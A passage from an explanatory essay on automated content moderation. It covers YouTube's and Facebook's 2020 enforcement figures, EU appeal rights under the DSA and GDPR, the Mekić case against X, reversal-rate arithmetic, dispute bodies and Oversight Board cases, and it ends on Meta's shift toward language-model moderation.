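Writing rules for Automoderator takes different skills from judging posts. Moderators can use regular expressions, short formulas that match patterns of text, and must anticipate how people will misspell, quote or joke about a word. Robert Peck, who moderated two large image communities, could not use Automoderator to analyse pictures. He told MIT Technology Review that he instead had it check titles for patterns typical of automated spam accounts, such as frequent parentheses. Peck also said he would be lost without it, so the extra work can be worthwhile.

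Moderators often discover a rule's faults only after it has affected users. *ModSandbox* (2022), which drew on surveys and interviews with Reddit moderators, describes them correcting individual mistakes by hand or updating the rule as an afterthought. It proposes software that predicts a rule's likely errors before the rule takes effect. Such software would help with the problem in Lai and colleagues' delegation experiment, where one badly chosen word could affect thousands of posts.

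When a volunteer moderator on Reddit restores a post and sees which rule caught it, that moderator or a colleague can change the rule, so reviewing individual posts leads directly to supervising the system. A paid reviewer working for a contractor who restores the village video usually cannot retrain the classifier or change its threshold, so preventing the next mistake depends on whether the platform passes the correction to someone who can.

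### When platforms sent reviewers home

In March 2020, the pandemic forced platforms to send many reviewers home. This created a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes the conditions they want to study. If human review prevents wrongful removals, there should have been more of them while review was reduced.

YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that software has flagged. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that, with fewer reviewers available during the pandemic, the company had to choose between removing only what they could check and letting software remove more without review. It chose the second and accepted lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube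 Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

The changes at YouTube and Facebook between the first and second quarters of 2020 did not all go in the same direction:

| Measure | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: appeals against video removals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
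| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Facebook: action on terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Facebook: terrorism posts restored | 199,200 | 533,000 |
| Instagram: appeals over terrorism removals | 8,100 | 0 |
| Instagram: terrorism posts restored | 690 | 70 |

YouTube's removals and appeals both roughly doubled, but Tubefilter (2020) reported that reinstatements nearly quadrupled. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. If removals had stayed as accurate as before, reinstatements should only have doubled. The larger increase supports YouTube's own statement that automated decisions were in some cases less accurate than human ones.

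YouTube also deliberately made removal more aggressive during the reviewer shortage, so the figures combine the effects of less review and more aggressive removal. The company assigned extra staff to appeals, which could have led to more reinstatements. It also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most removals that nobody had reviewed, and users with no strike to contest had less reason to appeal. In June 2020, the company updated its appeal totals to exclude appeals against actions other than removals, such as age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

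The pandemic's apparent effect on the volume of removals also depends on the quarter used for comparison. YouTube said video removals in spring 2020 had more than doubled from the previous quarter, to 11.4 million, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). But Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reported nearly 9 million removals in the same quarter of 2019, so the increase over a year was only about 27%.

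Facebook's figures show that a platform can also remove less content when it loses reviewers. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook relied heavily on people to find suicide and self-injury content and to improve the software that looked for copies. According to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), reviewers could not assess the most graphic material at home, so the company began bringing small numbers of them back to its offices.

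The shortage probably explains only part of that decline. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) gives a figure of 5 million for the last quarter of 2019. Most of the decline, from 5 million to 1.7 million, therefore happened in the next quarter, which was largely over before reviewers went home. Action on hate speech rose sharply, but Rosen attributed this to expanded detection in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese, and to better detection in English.

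Appeals declined more clearly. Facebook could not always offer them, and Instagram recorded none that quarter. The EFF pointed out that Instagram's restorations of posts removed as terrorist content fell from 690 in the first quarter, 500 of them after appeals, to 70 in the second. Instagram restored just ten items in the child nudity and sexual exploitation category. Removals in both categories also fell, but by much less than restorations, so many wrongly removed posts probably stayed down.

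The EFF contrasted this with Facebook, where it said appeals were available, but its own figures do not support that explanation. Without user appeals, Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content. During the press call, the company said users could still register disagreement and that its teams examined these signals in aggregate to find problems. Finding one faulty match could lead Facebook to restore thousands of copies, which is the kind of correction supporters of systemic supervision want. But Facebook did not publish why it restored the posts, and Instagram's 70 restorations show that the same company could leave users of another service with very little correction.

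The shortage also weakened systemic supervision. Facebook prioritized removing harmful content over some of its measurement work, and could not calculate how common graphic violence and adult nudity were on its services that quarter. Sampling decisions takes staff time, so platforms that rely on it still need qualified people.

A better test would also show whether the changes reversed when reviewers returned. Facebook had brought many reviewers back online by August, and Rosen credited both their return and better technology for increased action on bullying and on organised hate on Instagram. Because both changed at once, their effects cannot be separated in the figures. The episode is good evidence that reviewers had been preventing or correcting some mistakes, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

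### The conditions reviewers work in

Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn write in *Inside content moderation* that platforms outsource much of their review to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where people assess distressing material in insecure jobs. Companies largely develop the rules and algorithms elsewhere. Reviewers may therefore know the local language and politics better than the people who wrote the policy, but have little say in changing it.

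Automation can make the remaining work harder for human moderators. Stenzel and colleagues cite research finding that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. In research that Barnoy cites, commercial moderators had hoped that software would take over repetitive "cleaning" so that they could spend more time improving the culture of discussion.

A reasonable quota also depends on how difficult the queue is. Suppose reviewers handle 800 easy posts that take five seconds each and 200 hard ones that take a minute each. The average is 16 seconds. If software takes over the easy posts and the platform keeps the same target, reviewers will have about a quarter of the time they need. The platform could then report the same number of human reviews, even though each one would be much less useful.

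YouTube and Facebook did not give reviewers' time per item, quotas or accuracy targets when they announced their 2020 results. The EFF criticised Facebook for not disclosing how it trained reviewers or how they worked with its automated tools. Wagner's figure of a few seconds per item and the 18 seconds in Calabrese and colleagues' experiment cannot replace the missing information.

An accuracy target that penalises reviewers for correctly overruling a flag can discourage independent judgement as much as a time limit can. Reviewers are then formally allowed to change a decision but have good reason not to.

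Some evidence suggests that reviewers do disagree with automated decisions. OpenWeb's moderators did so in four of Barnoy's ten cases, and YouTube's statement about clearing millions of flagged videos implies that its reviewers do so routinely. However, YouTube did not say how many flags its reviewers wrongly approved, and its figure predates language models that could give reviewers a persuasive written reason for each flag.

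Language limits what reviewers can correct. Stenzel and colleagues report that platforms invest very little in moderating minority languages. Bluesky's log allows a partial check because it includes each post's language tag. English accounted for 97% of posts labelled "rude", 93% of those labelled "threat" and 90% of those labelled "intolerant", the three labels that people apply. It accounted for 69% of posts labelled "porn" and 65% of those labelled "sexual", which are labels that software applies mostly to images.

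One explanation is that Bluesky's moderators cover English much better than other languages. But English speakers may also report more posts, and many image posts have no language tag, which lowers English's share of the automated labels. Testing the first explanation would require comparing how long reported posts in each language waited for a decision and how often the reviewer who made it could read them.

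## Appeal rights in Europe and how often decisions are reversed

In the European Union, platforms have to explain their moderation decisions, hear complaints about them and publish figures on the results. These duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

### What platforms owe their users

The Act lets a platform remove a post automatically, but Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts and rule behind it, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge it. The owner of the village video should learn that the platform applied its rule on terrorist propaganda and that software found the match.

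Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies under Article 21 or go to court.

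The Act thus leaves human involvement to the appeal stage, but it does provide the kind of forum Bovens described. Regulators can question a platform, and fines for the largest can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing an account that provides someone's income would probably qualify, but removing one comment may be too trivial.

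In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for platforms to avoid Article 22 by having a reviewer approve whatever the software proposes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software estimated how likely people were to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it so strongly that it played a determining role. Otherwise, the woman might have had no way to learn how the software had reached her score, because the lender would not know and the agency would not have to tell her.

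The same reasoning could apply to an automated flag. Suppose the village video scores 0.80 and goes to a reviewer who approves almost every flag within seconds. If the flag effectively determines the outcome, a court could treat it as the decision and disregard the reviewer's approval. That would achieve much of what Wagner proposed for quasi-automation. But it is unclear how far the ruling extends to a platform's own reviewers, because in SCHUFA one company produced the score and another made the loan decision. A user would also struggle to prove that reviewers defer to the software without knowing how often they overturn its flags.

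A company may still make automated decisions if they are necessary for its contract with the user, if the user explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The Digital Services Act arguably counts as an authorising law, in which case its complaint procedure would be the main safeguard. The legal basis matters to the dispute over individual review because the GDPR provides for human intervention for the person affected, while Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, on Griffin and Stallman's reading, requires only that staff supervise the process.

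### Five days out of the search results

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, criticised an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. His post on X linked to a news article whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post, and his account stopped appearing in searches. X did not tell him, and he learned of the restriction from users who could not find his account. Five days later, after a further review, X concluded that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. X corrected the error fairly quickly, but without giving Mekić reasons or a hearing.

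Mekić asked X for the data behind the restriction and sued when X referred him only in general terms to its privacy policy. X argued that the decision was not automated, because people had set the detection system's parameters. The Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) rejected this argument, which would have made almost any software decision count as a human one. It held that a decision has human involvement only if a person assesses the restriction, has the authority to change it and considers all the relevant data. It also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly, partly because he used the account for work.

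The court accepted that X could restrict the account while it investigated, but faulted X for keeping Mekić uninformed. The judge ordered X to disclose the factors behind the decision or pay €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

In a separate case decided a day later, the same court found that X had also violated Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. X argued that explaining restrictions of this kind was disproportionate, but the court found no such exception in the Act (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*). Mekić received $1.87 in damages, the share of his subscription fee for the days when his account was hidden.

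Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that X offered Mekić some of the information on condition that he sign a confidentiality agreement, that he refused, and that the court later upheld the daily penalties. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him extensive access to his data (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*). The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the ruling shows companies can refuse such access only in exceptional circumstances. The ruling came two and a half years after a restriction that lasted five days, and few users have the legal knowledge or patience to pursue a case for that long.

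The 2024 ruling on automation states what a reviewer must be able to do, but it leaves open the harder question of whether a hurried approval would count as human involvement. The judge did not have to decide this because nobody had looked at Mekić's post before X restricted his account.

In a Belgian case, Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, won €27,279 from Meta over hidden limits on his visibility, Leerssen reports. The court in Ghent found that Meta had not disclosed its use of automated decision-making or explained its logic and consequences, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

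According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the Court of Justice clarified in February 2025 that such an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. A language model's written rationale would not meet this standard if it did not reflect how the system produced the label.

### An appeal with no room for an argument

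A reviewer cannot consider all the relevant information if the user has no way to supply it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to The Brussels Times, users could appeal but could not explain why they disagreed or submit evidence.

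An appeal like this can catch a careless mistake, but it does not meet the standard for a hearing, even if an experienced person decides every case.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. Within four months, Meta must add a text box where users can explain their complaint and let them attach up to three files. It also agreed to make the form for reporting illegal content available within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20, and to stop urging people to consult a lawyer before they use it.

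Meta avoided a fine that could have exceeded €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The threat of a fine probably helped produce a change that no individual appeal could have achieved, though individual complaints may have contributed too. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reported that, after the October finding, Commission officials said they had hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, and one described how hard it was to appeal when Facebook blocked a page. This fits Klonick's view that individual cases help to correct a system.

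The new form will improve decisions only if someone with enough time reads what users write. The reported commitments on appeals cover what users can send, but not who reads it or how much time that person has.

### What a 30% reversal rate can mean

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports these totals and presents them as a success for users' rights. The totals show that appeals produce results on a large scale, but they don't show how many wrongful removals remain.

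Far more decisions go uncontested. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the public DSA Transparency Database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.58 billion records from the eight largest social media platforms over eight months of 2024. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million from the same platforms in the second half of 2025. At those rates, the eight would make between 2.5 and 4.7 billion decisions in two years. The 165 million appeals would then cover roughly 3% to 7% of them, and platforms would have reversed 1% or 2% of all decisions. The real shares are probably lower, because the appeals are not limited to these eight platforms and the database omits many decisions.

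The people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who knows that a post was harmless has more reason to complain than someone who was caught selling drugs, although a person whose income depends on an account may appeal whatever the merits. Others do not know that they can appeal or do not think it is worth the trouble. A reversal rate combines these choices with the quality of the review:

reversal rate = (*A* × *d* + *B* × *m*) ÷ (*A* + *B*)

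Here *A* is the number of appeals against wrongful removals and *B* is the number against correct ones. The share of the wrongful removals under appeal that the platform reverses is *d*, and the share of the correct ones that it reverses by mistake is *m*. The test of correction depends on a different quantity:

share of wrongful removals corrected = *A* × *d* ÷ *W*

*W* is the total number of wrongful removals, including those that nobody appealed. It does not appear in the first formula, so a reversal rate alone cannot show whether a platform passes the test. Two invented platforms illustrate the problem, on the assumption that neither reverses a correct removal:

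| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Reversals | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of wrongful removals corrected | 60% | 6% |

Each platform would report 100,000 removals, 4,000 appeals and 1,200 reversals. But Platform A makes few mistakes and corrects most of them, while Platform B makes ten times as many and leaves 94% of them uncorrected. A third platform could reach the same reversal rate by restoring 30% of contested posts at random.

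A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, since it can reflect excellent first decisions or reviewers who uphold whatever decision they see. Changes over time are easier to interpret when outsiders know something about the cause, as they did when YouTube's rate doubled in 2020.

A reversal rate also does not show that a person heard the appeal. The Act requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, the grounds for them, the decisions, the median time taken and the number of reversals, but it does not require them to separate complaints that a person examined from those that software processed under supervision. Meta's first reports under the Act did not make clear which handled its appeals. The Commission's total of 165 million does not separate them either, so it would look the same if a second classifier had reviewed all those complaints and reversed 30% of them.

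### Error rates in the new transparency reports

*W* cannot be estimated from appeals. The closest published figures are the error rates that large platforms must report for their moderation software. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), platforms published these in a common machine-readable format for the first time in early 2026, which lets outsiders compare the reports with the database.

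Trujillo and colleagues collected the reports of the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last is an estimate of how many of the items a platform tested had broken a rule, which follows from the other three if the platform measured them all on the same items:

share that broke a rule = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

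| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100%, which is impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
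| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the software judged correctly, and it looks high when violations are rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 posts break a rule. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 260 of them, miss 240 and wrongly flag about 11 harmless posts. Its accuracy would be 99.7%, even though it missed almost half of the violations.

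The accuracy figures are probably not comparable, judging by the last column. Facebook seems to have tested its software on material that was nearly all harmless, and TikTok on material that nearly all broke the rules. Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from one set of items, so it may have measured them separately or averaged them across groups. If YouTube's recall figure is correct, its software missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations. That is hard to believe of a platform that relies so heavily on automated detection, and YouTube may have defined recall differently.

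Precision is the most useful measure of wrongful removals. A precision of 0.96 means that about four in every 100 posts the software acted on did not break a rule. Facebook reported taking 172 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules in six months. If its precision applied to all of them, nearly 7 million were wrong. Most of the other platforms' figures imply that 2% to 6% of actions were wrong, while users seem to have won reversals in only 1% or 2% of all decisions. This comparison is rough because it draws on different periods and groups of platforms, but it suggests that appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected, even by the platforms' own measurements.

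Those measurements may also be too favourable. If a platform counts a removal as correct whenever a reviewer approves it, automation bias among the reviewers will raise the software's measured precision. An independent check would need outsiders to judge a random sample of removals, including those nobody contested.

The reports were also supposed to break error rates down by official EU language, which could show whether users of less widely spoken languages face more mistakes. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest did not break them down by either.

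### Reports and records that disagree

A platform's report and its database records should describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found that they often do not, as these counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules show:

| Platform | Actions in the report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
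| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

YouTube reported about 175 times as many of these actions as it recorded in the database. When a record is missing, outsiders cannot check whether the user received reasons, since the platform may have notified the user without sending a copy to the database. These gaps affect the main kind of decision, because the Commission says 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms.

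The records on automation are no more reliable. X marked nearly all of its decisions in the database as made without automation, even though it made most of them almost as soon as the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their database records as fully automated. TikTok labelled 91% of its records as fully automated. These differences may partly reflect how each company defines "automated". A company that uses software throughout but has people supervise it might call the whole process partly automated. The label has legal consequences for users, because a person who does not know that software made a decision is unlikely to invoke Article 22.

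Staffing figures are similarly hard to use. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without saying which languages they work in. Meta counted the same moderators for both Facebook and Instagram, and some of them also handle content from outside the EU. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it employed in total. Even a reliable headcount would not show how many people decide appeals or how long they spend on each.

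Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams may produce the reports and the database records. X received the lowest possible score for its database records and one of the highest for its report. They recommend automatic checks before publication, which would catch many formatting errors and some contradictions. Disagreements about what the categories mean would be harder to fix.

Tessa and colleagues compared the database's first 100 days with a similar period about a year later and found that the original concerns about transparency persisted, so these problems are not just early difficulties with a new format. Readers can use the reports and the database to find contradictions within one company's figures, but both are too unreliable for ranking platforms by how well they treat users.

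### Disputes decided outside the platform

Independent dispute bodies avoid part of this problem, because someone outside the company judges whether its decision was right. Appeals Centre Europe, the body that Hughes runs, checks whether platforms applied their own policies correctly, with reference to human rights. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made more than 10,200 decisions. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its May 2026 *Transparency Report*.

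Those were only 2,907 cases. In another 7,378, or 72% of all its decisions, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Combining the two groups gives an overturn rate of 88%. The default rule stops a platform from winning by withholding content, but a default ruling does not show whether the platform's original decision was wrong.

The 59% is itself an average of very different disputes:

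| What the user contested | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of their content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A decision to leave content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of their account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of the reviewed cases concerned content that platforms had left up, and organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of them. For wrongful removals, the reversal rate is 52%. The village video would probably fall under the policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, where the Centre overturned 22 of the 36 removals it reviewed. These results suggest that platforms get many contested cases of this kind wrong, but 36 cases are too few to give a precise rate.

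Account suspensions are an example of how uninformative an average can be. They were the most common type of dispute, but the Centre saw the content in very few of them. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre upheld most of the suspensions it reviewed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the others were similar. A platform might find evidence more easily in clear cases, or prefer to send the cases it expects to win.

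The results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, require the same caution. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified in the proceedings it concluded in 2025, but 72.1% when it counted only cases with a substantive legal review. In disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, User Rights decided 66% without the necessary information, almost always for the user. Eder, Russo and their colleagues work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's growth, though they report the missing information openly.

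Letting users explain themselves may change the outcome of an appeal. Before it rules on a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, and platforms then reversed their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some platforms may have reversed decisions to save time or money, not because the explanation persuaded them. Facebook and Instagram users could not include such an explanation in an internal appeal.

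These bodies handle very few cases. Over two years, platforms left in place about 115 million of the decisions that users contested internally. The Centre decided about 10,000 disputes in one year, taking an average of 65 days per dispute. Users do not have to complain to the platform first, so an overturned decision does not always mean that an internal reviewer missed the mistake.

Platforms must engage with dispute bodies in good faith, but the bodies' decisions are not binding. By one of User Rights' measures, TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' decisions in almost 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaigning organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. When a platform refuses to carry out a decision, the user who won the dispute may get little more than a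 written opinion that they were right. But the Act lists carrying out such decisions as one way large platforms can reduce the risks they create, which gives the Commission grounds to ask Meta why it so rarely does so.

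## Failures in individual cases, and Meta's replacement of reviewers with AI

Reversal rates show how often platforms overturn their own decisions, but not what happens inside a company after a reviewer finds a mistake. The Oversight Board can sometimes find this out by sending Meta written questions, and it publishes much of what it learns. Meta must obey the Board's ruling on a post but can decline its wider recommendations. The Board hears few cases and chooses them for the issues they raise, so its cases are good evidence of how a failure can happen but very poor evidence of how common failures are.

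### A cartoon and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It resembled the crest of the national police but showed three officers with raised batons kicking someone who lay bleeding on the ground. The cartoon broke none of Facebook's rules. Facebook removed it anyway 16 months later, when it had three views and nobody had reported it.

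The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a human mistake. Meta stores hashes of images it has already judged in what it calls Media Matching Service banks. Software compares posts with each bank and handles matches as Meta has set for that bank, for example by deleting them, covering them with a warning or leaving them alone. A reviewer had wrongly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations, and the software then removed copies of it. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the check failed.

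Of the users whose copies of the cartoon were removed, 215 appealed, and reviewers found in favour of 210 of them (98%). Each of these decisions corrected one removal, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could trigger more removals.

Meta had systems meant to catch this. One flagged banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team at about the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image and removed it from the bank. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had alerted the staff responsible for re-examining it.

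The reversal rate is therefore a misleading measure of how many of the mistakes were corrected here. Meta verified the total number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. If one affected user in 20 appealed, for example, the software removed about 4,300 copies, and successful appeals corrected 5% of those mistakes.

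The user who brought the case lost the appeal. Meta dropped its mistaken claim that the cartoon broke the rule on dangerous organisations, but then wrongly upheld the removal under its rule against inciting violence. The user told the Board that they did not understand why the post had been removed. When the alleged violation changes during an appeal, the user has no chance to answer the new allegation, so this appeal failed the test of giving users reasons and a hearing.

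Meta reversed the remaining removals and their penalties only after the Board selected the case. Reviewers' 210 correct decisions had not led Meta to do this, so it took an outside body to make the company answer for the removals, and then only for one image.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* helps to explain the delay. Different teams ran the banks to different standards, and no single team could introduce a common fix. This is Bovens's problem of many hands within one company. Some established banks already pulled out images with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible re-review. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops a bank from acting on a group of images after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a high enough proportion of appeals succeed.

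Meta did not give its thresholds, but if the breaker tripped after ten successful appeals with a success rate of at least 80%, it would probably have stopped the cartoon's removal after ten or eleven appeals. It would not protect an image whose removal few people appeal, however many copies the software removes.

The Board had also asked Meta to publish how often it wrongly banks content under each policy. Meta refused, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people. So outsiders cannot tell whether the mistake with the cartoon was rare.

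### Forty-five flags and two opposite decisions

In the cartoon case, software repeated a mistake that people had made. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes a case in which software repeatedly flagged a lawful news report and reviewers could not agree about it.

In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video of a politician addressing Pakistan's parliament. The politician described an ancient Egyptian "tradition" of sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods, and recalled saying that Pakistan would not heal until it hanged public officials, including members of the military. He included himself among the guilty. Elections were approaching, and users shared the post about 20,000 times.

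Between June and September, Meta's software flagged the post 45 times as a possible violation. Reviewers examined two of the resulting reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second decided that the post broke the rule against inciting violence. The post stayed up because the outlet belonged to Meta's cross-check programme, which sent the post for further review. Specialists eventually cleared it, and the Board agreed with them. The outlet was reporting the speech rather than endorsing it, and the threat was figurative.

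The decision does not explain why the two reviewers disagreed. The caption and the text over the video both repeated the line about hanging officials, so a reviewer who read those and skipped most of the speech would have seen its most alarming part without the context. Meta acknowledged that reviewers working at scale can struggle to tell real threats from heated rhetoric. Only its specialists, who look at context in more detail, had judged this speech to be rhetoric.

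The first reviewer's decision also failed to settle the matter, since another report reached a second reviewer. Repeated review can be dangerous for a harmless post if a single adverse decision is enough to remove it:

chance of wrongful removal = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Here *q* is the chance that one reviewer wrongly finds a violation, and *n* is the number of reviews. If *q* is 10%, two reviews give a 19% chance of wrongful removal and ten reviews give 65%. If reviewers had examined all 45 reports, removal would have been almost certain. The formula assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently and that nobody treats an earlier clearance as final. A platform can reduce the risk by keeping a record of clearances. Meta could already do this for some content, because it also keeps "ignore" banks of permitted material that its software should leave alone.

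The final result was correct, but it depended on protection that ordinary accounts lack. Without cross-check, Facebook could have removed the news outlet's post as soon as the second reviewer found a violation. The rules were also unclear to users. Meta allowed people to share threats in order to raise awareness of them, but until December 2023 it mentioned this exception only in its internal guidance, so an outlet appealing against a removal would not have known it could rely on the exception.

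Meta itself referred the case to the Board and answered all 18 of the Board's questions. This was real scrutiny, but it happened because Meta requested it.

### Bans that users cannot take to the Board

Users who lose an account have less protection than users who lose a post. The Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The Board upheld the ban, but the facts show that the process had worked badly for the journalist whom the account threatened.

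Two of the account's posts showed her face with a bullseye over it. Meta did not review them promptly, and acted only after she complained to employees she knew, who had to escalate her complaints twice. The first time, Meta removed a post that insulted her but left up both bullseye posts. The second time, it recognised them as threats and banned the account. Someone without contacts at the company might have waited much longer.

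Meta had already blocked the account from broadcasting live on ten occasions, seven of them for 30 days. Repeated violations on Facebook can lead to increasingly long suspensions, but Meta does not use these on Instagram, so the next step was a permanent ban. The Board suggested that a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be fairer, and that Meta's delay in dealing with the threats had deprived the account holder of chances to change his behaviour.

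Many of the public comments came from people who said that Meta had banned them by mistake. Some said it had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. Some had opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support, but could not get useful help. Meta then disabled some of the new accounts too, because banned users may not open another.

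These complaints are unverified, and some commenters may have deserved their bans. But the Board had received similar complaints since 2020 and had no authority to hear them as appeals. It could decide this case only because Meta referred it. Users in the EU can go to an independent dispute body, but Meta rarely supplies the content such a body needs to judge a ban. If the commenters' complaints are accurate, they received no correction, adequate reasons or hearing, and no forum could make Meta respond.

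Engadget reported that the Board made no formal recommendations because this was a test case. The improvements it suggested included letting users explain their appeals in writing. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* says the Board also suggested a dashboard showing a user's violations and the part AI played in moderating their posts. Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after reviewing the Board's proposals.

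### Language models take over the review queue

In March 2026, while the Board was considering that case, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for enforcement, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that those companies include Accenture and that the new tools use large language models.

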